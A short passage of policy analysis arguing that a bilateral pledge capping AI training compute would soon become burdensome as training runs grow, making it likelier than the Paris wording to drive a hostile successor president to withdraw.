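The main danger would still be the burden of complying. If the largest training runs used 2 × 10^26 operations when the pledge began, and that figure tripled every year, they would reach the limit after about a year and a half. A president elected after that would inherit a pledge that was holding companies back. The two governments could prevent this by raising the limit every March, but the pledge would then restrain nobody. The rewritten pledge is more likely than the Paris wording to provoke a hostile successor into leaving, because only the rewritten pledge would require him to give something up.
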